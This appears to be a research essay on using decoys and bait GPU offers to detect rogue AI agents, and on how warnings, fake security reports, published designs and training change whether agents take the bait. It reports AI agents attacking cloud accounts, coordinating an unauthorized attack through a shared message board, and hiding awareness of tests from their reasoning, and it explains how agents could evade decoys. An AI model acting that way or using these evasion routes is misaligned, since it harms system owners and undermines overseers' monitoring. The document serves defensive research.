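The testers had little reason to be careful, because the network had no live defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences. A rogue agent with something to lose might stay away from suspicious sellers instead of investigating them. The pattern may also look more consistent than it was, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left out comparisons that were not statistically significant and counted both quicker contact with decoys and a slower start on real machines as successes for deception.

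Warning testers about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect, although some of them blamed the imaginary decoys for their failures. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy, since real networks have mistakes and oddities that people could take for traps. The GPU market also has many oddities, so a false rumor of decoys might work better there.

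### Knowing that decoys exist and knowing how they work

Ferguson-Walter also describes an earlier trial that tested how much an attacker has to know. A team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

In the first round, the team knew nothing about the decoys, and 83% of its exploits went to decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. Before the second round, the researchers told the team that there were decoys. The team became more cautious and switched to a different type of machine, but got no better at avoiding decoys. In the third round, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team confidently labeled some real machines as decoys and never concluded that the network had none.

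For the fourth round, the team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. But they now knew what would set off an alert, and avoided detection by using older, slower methods.

The result comes from a single team that learned from each round, so it is only suggestive. It agrees with the experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues, in which AI agents recognized far more honeypots once they knew how to interpret the signs. So a defender who announces that some GPU offers are bait probably gives away much less than one who explains how the bait works.

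### What a warning does to AI agents

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, tested the same idea with AI agents. For its *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, ten models attacked a cloud account on the company's test range in 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs that gained this access, a canary alerted the defender before the attack succeeded. The median alert came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

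Tracebit also told some agents that they might be facing deception. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the warning made them "significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes". Tracebit's announcements give no figures for the drop, though hrbrmstr mentions a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7.

An agent can do less damage because it avoids decoys, avoids anything that looks valuable, or spends its time checking. Any of these helps a company protect its own account, but someone using bait to count rogue agents needs to know whether warned agents set off fewer canaries. The announcements don't cover that.

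Cox, who co-founded Tracebit, points out that defenders can't rely on this effect because the attacker writes the agent's instructions. An attacker can add a warning in one sentence. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) describes asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help attacking several cloud resources. The model reversed its advice when he mentioned that there could be a honeypot. This was a single exchange with a model that is now old, but Cox expected even unsophisticated attackers to start adding such reminders to their prompts. A person who launches a rogue agent could do the same, as could an agent that leaves notes for its own copies.

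### Why the questionnaire seemed to show the opposite

These results seem to conflict with the questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues, in which models took most of the bait they had identified as traps. If models take bait they already suspect, a warning seems unlikely to stop them.

Part of the explanation is that the questionnaire asked every model to look for traps. Without an unwarned group for comparison, the results could not show whether the warning made the models more careful.

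The two studies also measured different things. Prinos and colleagues counted marks on traps, while Tracebit measured how much damage an agent did. The warned testers in the Tularosa study targeted more decoys but made less progress, so a warned AI agent might also take plenty of bait and achieve little.

The agents' instructions may matter as well. In Tracebit's follow-up study, *Context Bombs* (2026), the agents were told to act stealthily where possible. If the first benchmark used similar instructions, a warned agent had a reason to leave suspicious things alone. The models answering the questionnaire had no such reason.

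If the last explanation is right, a warning about bait offers would affect an agent trying to stay hidden much more than one with no reason to hide. A coding agent that needs a GPU to finish its task might read the warning and rent from the cheapest seller anyway.

### False warnings

*Making attacking agents pay* (Tracebit, 2026) covers 773 runs with seven models. Each agent started with limited access to a cloud account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. The account always contained ordinary canaries. In the version that produced the most striking result, Tracebit also planted a fake security report that labeled real targets as canaries.

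GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the fake report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, even though they could have exploited the targets it warned them about.

The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but it applies to only four of the seven models. When Tracebit used all nine of its deception techniques together, those four models reached no objectives in 40 runs. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. But Astra's runs took 81 minutes on average instead of 9, and it completed fewer than half as many objectives.

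Tracebit reports that it has "already found more capable models harder to deceive". Astra's result is consistent with that, though seven models are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern holds, less capable agents are the most likely to fall for a false warning.

Tracebit designed the traps, ran the tests, and has a clear interest in the results. It has described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself, because its canaries have to deceive them. To its credit, it admits to being "naturally biased", and it excluded refusals and technical failures instead of counting them as successful defenses. Independent researchers would need to repeat the tests elsewhere before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

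Tracebit placed false labels on its own machines. A defender could try something similar with compute by publishing a list that falsely identifies GPU sellers as decoys, but this would damage other people's businesses. A dishonest seller could also use such a list against its competitors.

### Published material and training data

An agent doesn't need a warning to suspect bait if its model learned about baiting during training. Using decoys is already standard public advice. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), from another company that sells canaries, notes that OpenAI recommended deception at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had recommended it earlier that year. Tracebit expects its research to enter training sets soon and has published some of its trap texts for anyone to use.

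Models recognize some public tests. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents recognized that they were in a well-known security test. A public test has fixed tasks that a model may have seen in its training data or that an agent can look up. But if a defender keeps a bait offer private, a model has no specific offer to remember, and could learn only that such offers exist and what they tend to look like.

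Agents may also fail to use general knowledge of this kind. Researchers had been publishing ways to recognize open-source honeypots for years, so the models that Cordeiro and colleagues tested had probably seen some of that work. Yet the models made little use of it until they were reminded. Articles about bait offers might have just as little effect on an agent that isn't reminded of them.

Publishing a particular bait design matters more. If a model then avoids that bait, a defender can't tell whether it would avoid taking other people's property in general or only recognizes the bait from the published description. Any published safety test has the same problem, since a model may behave well because it recognizes the test.

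The recommendation in *Hacking the Hackers* to plant obvious bait everywhere could undermine itself. If many companies followed it, training data would come to include many accounts of AI agents caught by such bait, and later models would have more chances to learn what it looks like. Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen.

### Training that makes bait costly

A developer could deliberately train a model to avoid bait by penalizing it during reinforcement learning each time it takes a decoy. A model could also learn this by accident if its training tasks contain decoys that keep it from finishing. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on bait offers in either way.

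Whether baiting would accidentally train agents to be suspicious depends on how much taking the bait hurts the model's performance. *AgentLSD* (2026) tested agents on security challenges with planted decoys, and counted an agent as taking the bait if it made at least one request to a decoy.

| Model | Runs in which it took the bait | Solved the challenge after taking it | Solved the challenge without taking it |
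|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

If a developer trained these models on the challenges and rewarded them only for solutions, GPT-OSS would gain the most reward from avoiding bait, because it tended to get stuck on decoys. It spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other models. DeepSeek would gain almost nothing, because it solved the challenge just as often after taking the bait. The comparison is rough, since agents may take more bait on challenges they already find difficult.

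The DeepSeek agents took the most bait, although the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggested that the agents had often recognized the deception. This is another example of the recognition-action gap, and it occurred here because the bait did them no harm. A harmless decoy rental would likewise give a model in training no reason to avoid it.

Training can also make a model more suspicious of tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That result doesn't show that the model would have become warier of a GPU seller.

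Later findings suggest that such increases are becoming harder to track. Claude Opus 4.6 identified more tests than Opus 4.5 when asked, but mentioned them less often unprompted. Training on bait could likewise make a model more suspicious without the change appearing in its written reasoning.

The clearest precedent for learned suspicion involves planted instructions, which Reworr and Volkov used to identify AI visitors. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such instructions. As these efforts succeed, decoys that depend on planted instructions will identify fewer AI visitors. Ghifiardi avoided planted instructions and used only ordinary fake files and keys, so that the defense wouldn't depend on how a particular model responds to prompts.

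Agents could learn to distrust bait offers even if no developer is trying to defeat bait. Companies that sell shopping agents have a strong commercial reason to train them to avoid scams, and a model that has learned to distrust offers that are too good to be true may also distrust bait.

A model penalized in training for taking decoys might learn not to take things without permission, or it might learn only to avoid things that look like decoys. If every forbidden resource in the training tasks is a decoy, both lessons produce the same behavior, so the developer can't tell which one the model learned. A model that learned only to avoid apparent decoys could pass later bait tests and still take money from a real wallet.

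Getting caught doesn't necessarily teach an agent anything. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, the system cut off three agents for using a canary key. They made 58 more requests, all refused, and were still retrying the key minutes later. These agents used a small model, and a more capable one might have understood what had happened. But a model's weights don't normally change while it is working, so an agent that learns from being caught has to record the lesson in its notes or pass it on.

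### Agents that warn each other

In July 2026, AI agents passed information to each other on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorized shared message board. Agents that came across the board joined the attack. They were not using the board to look for compute, so it is conjecture that rogue agents would use one to list suspected decoys.

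If agents shared a list of sellers to avoid, each decoy might catch only one of them. Suppose 100 agents share such a list and a defender runs ten decoy rentals. If every caught agent immediately reports the seller, the defender will catch at most ten agents, however long the decoys stay online.

An agent can report a decoy only if it realizes it has been caught. If the defender only logs the customer, the agent sees an ordinary rental and has nothing to report. Pausing the machine or closing the account stops the agent's activity, but may also reveal the decoy to every agent that shares a list of known decoys. A defender therefore has to choose between stopping the agent quickly and keeping the decoy useful.

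A false entry on a shared list could also mislead the agents that trust it and turn a whole group away from an honest seller. Similarly, some agents gave up good targets because they believed Tracebit's fake report, which they had found in the account they were attacking.

### What widespread suspicion would cost

Rogue agents and authorized agents may run on the same models, so a developer can't easily make one group suspicious without affecting the other. Suspicious rogue agents take less bait, so decoys would detect fewer of them but might deter more. In the earlier worked example, an agent refused every offer once it thought more than about 21% of offers were decoys. Publicity could push an agent's estimate that high even if decoys were rare.

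When authorized agents are suspicious, honest sellers lose business, and most of the loss would fall on a few of them. Suppose authorized agents make 10,000 GPU rentals a month, spread evenly across real offers, and 5% of those offers have an odd feature that agents have learned to associate with bait. If the agents avoid that feature, 500 rentals move to other sellers. Buyers barely notice, because they can still choose from 95% of the offers, but the affected sellers lose all their business from AI agents. These sellers would tend to be new or small companies, or ones that let customers stay anonymous.

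This kind of suspicion is often wrong, as it was for the warned testers in the Tularosa study and for Gemini CLI. A model that had read a lot about bait offers but seen few examples might judge GPU sellers no more accurately.

Publicity about baiting could have the useful side effect of reducing false positives. If people and authorized agents learned that some no-questions-asked rentals were bait, many would switch to sellers that check identity. A rogue agent that couldn't pass the check would have fewer alternatives. Suppose a decoy had 999 legitimate customers and one rogue agent, and half the legitimate customers left. The defender would have about 500 customers to investigate instead of 1,000. But if the rogue agent were more cautious than the legitimate customers, it would leave before they did, and the defender would be investigating only legitimate customers.

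### Secrecy or disclosure

If the effect of warnings on AI agents holds up, hrbrmstr argues, disclosure would be a meaningful tool for defenders. Cox disagrees because defenders don't control an attacker's prompt. For bait offers, hrbrmstr seems more likely to be right, because defenders can publish a statement that some offers are decoys, and an agent may find it while looking for sellers. Tracebit's fake report also influenced agents without any change to their instructions.

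What defenders reveal matters as much as whether they reveal anything.

| What defenders disclose | Nearest evidence | Possible effect on bait offers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 of 30 unwarned testers tried to log in to a decoy | More agents accept, until word gets out |
| That decoys exist, but not where | 11 of 30 warned testers did so | More checking and fewer acceptances |
| How the decoys work | The expert team avoided alerts in its fourth round | Careful agents avoid the bait |
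| Decoys that don't exist | No significant effect in the Tularosa study, but it misled the expert team | Uncertain, and a loss of trust if exposed |

A defender who wants to find out whether rogue agents exist has good reason to keep the bait secret at first. A warning halved the number of testers who tried to log in. If a warning also halved the share of agents that accept an offer, the defender would need about twice as many visits from rogue agents to catch the same number. A defender who mainly wants to keep rogue agents away from rented compute has more to gain from announcing the bait.

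Decoys would be hard to keep secret for long. Advocates of rogue-agent honeypots want to pool results into a public measure of the threat, which would reveal that the decoys exist. A marketplace that hosts a decoy has to know about it, and so do any lawyers and ethics reviewers the defender consults. Decoys may also be unfair to legitimate customers, who rent a machine without knowing that the seller is there to watch them.

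Disclosing that decoys exist, without saying where they are, would partly address that concern. Honest buyers still couldn't tell which sellers are genuine. A public register of verified sellers would solve that problem, but a rogue agent could also read the register and avoid any seller not listed.

The order of these choices matters because a defender can reveal the bait at any time but can't undo the disclosure. Once a description of the bait has spread across the web, it may remain in the training data of later models. Defenders could first run the decoys quietly to learn how many customers they attract, then announce that decoys exist and see whether acceptances fall. They could publish overall counts after a delay and keep the designs private. Comparing acceptances before and after the announcement would give the first direct measurement of how publicity affects responses to bait offers,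 although agents' abilities would also be changing in the meantime.
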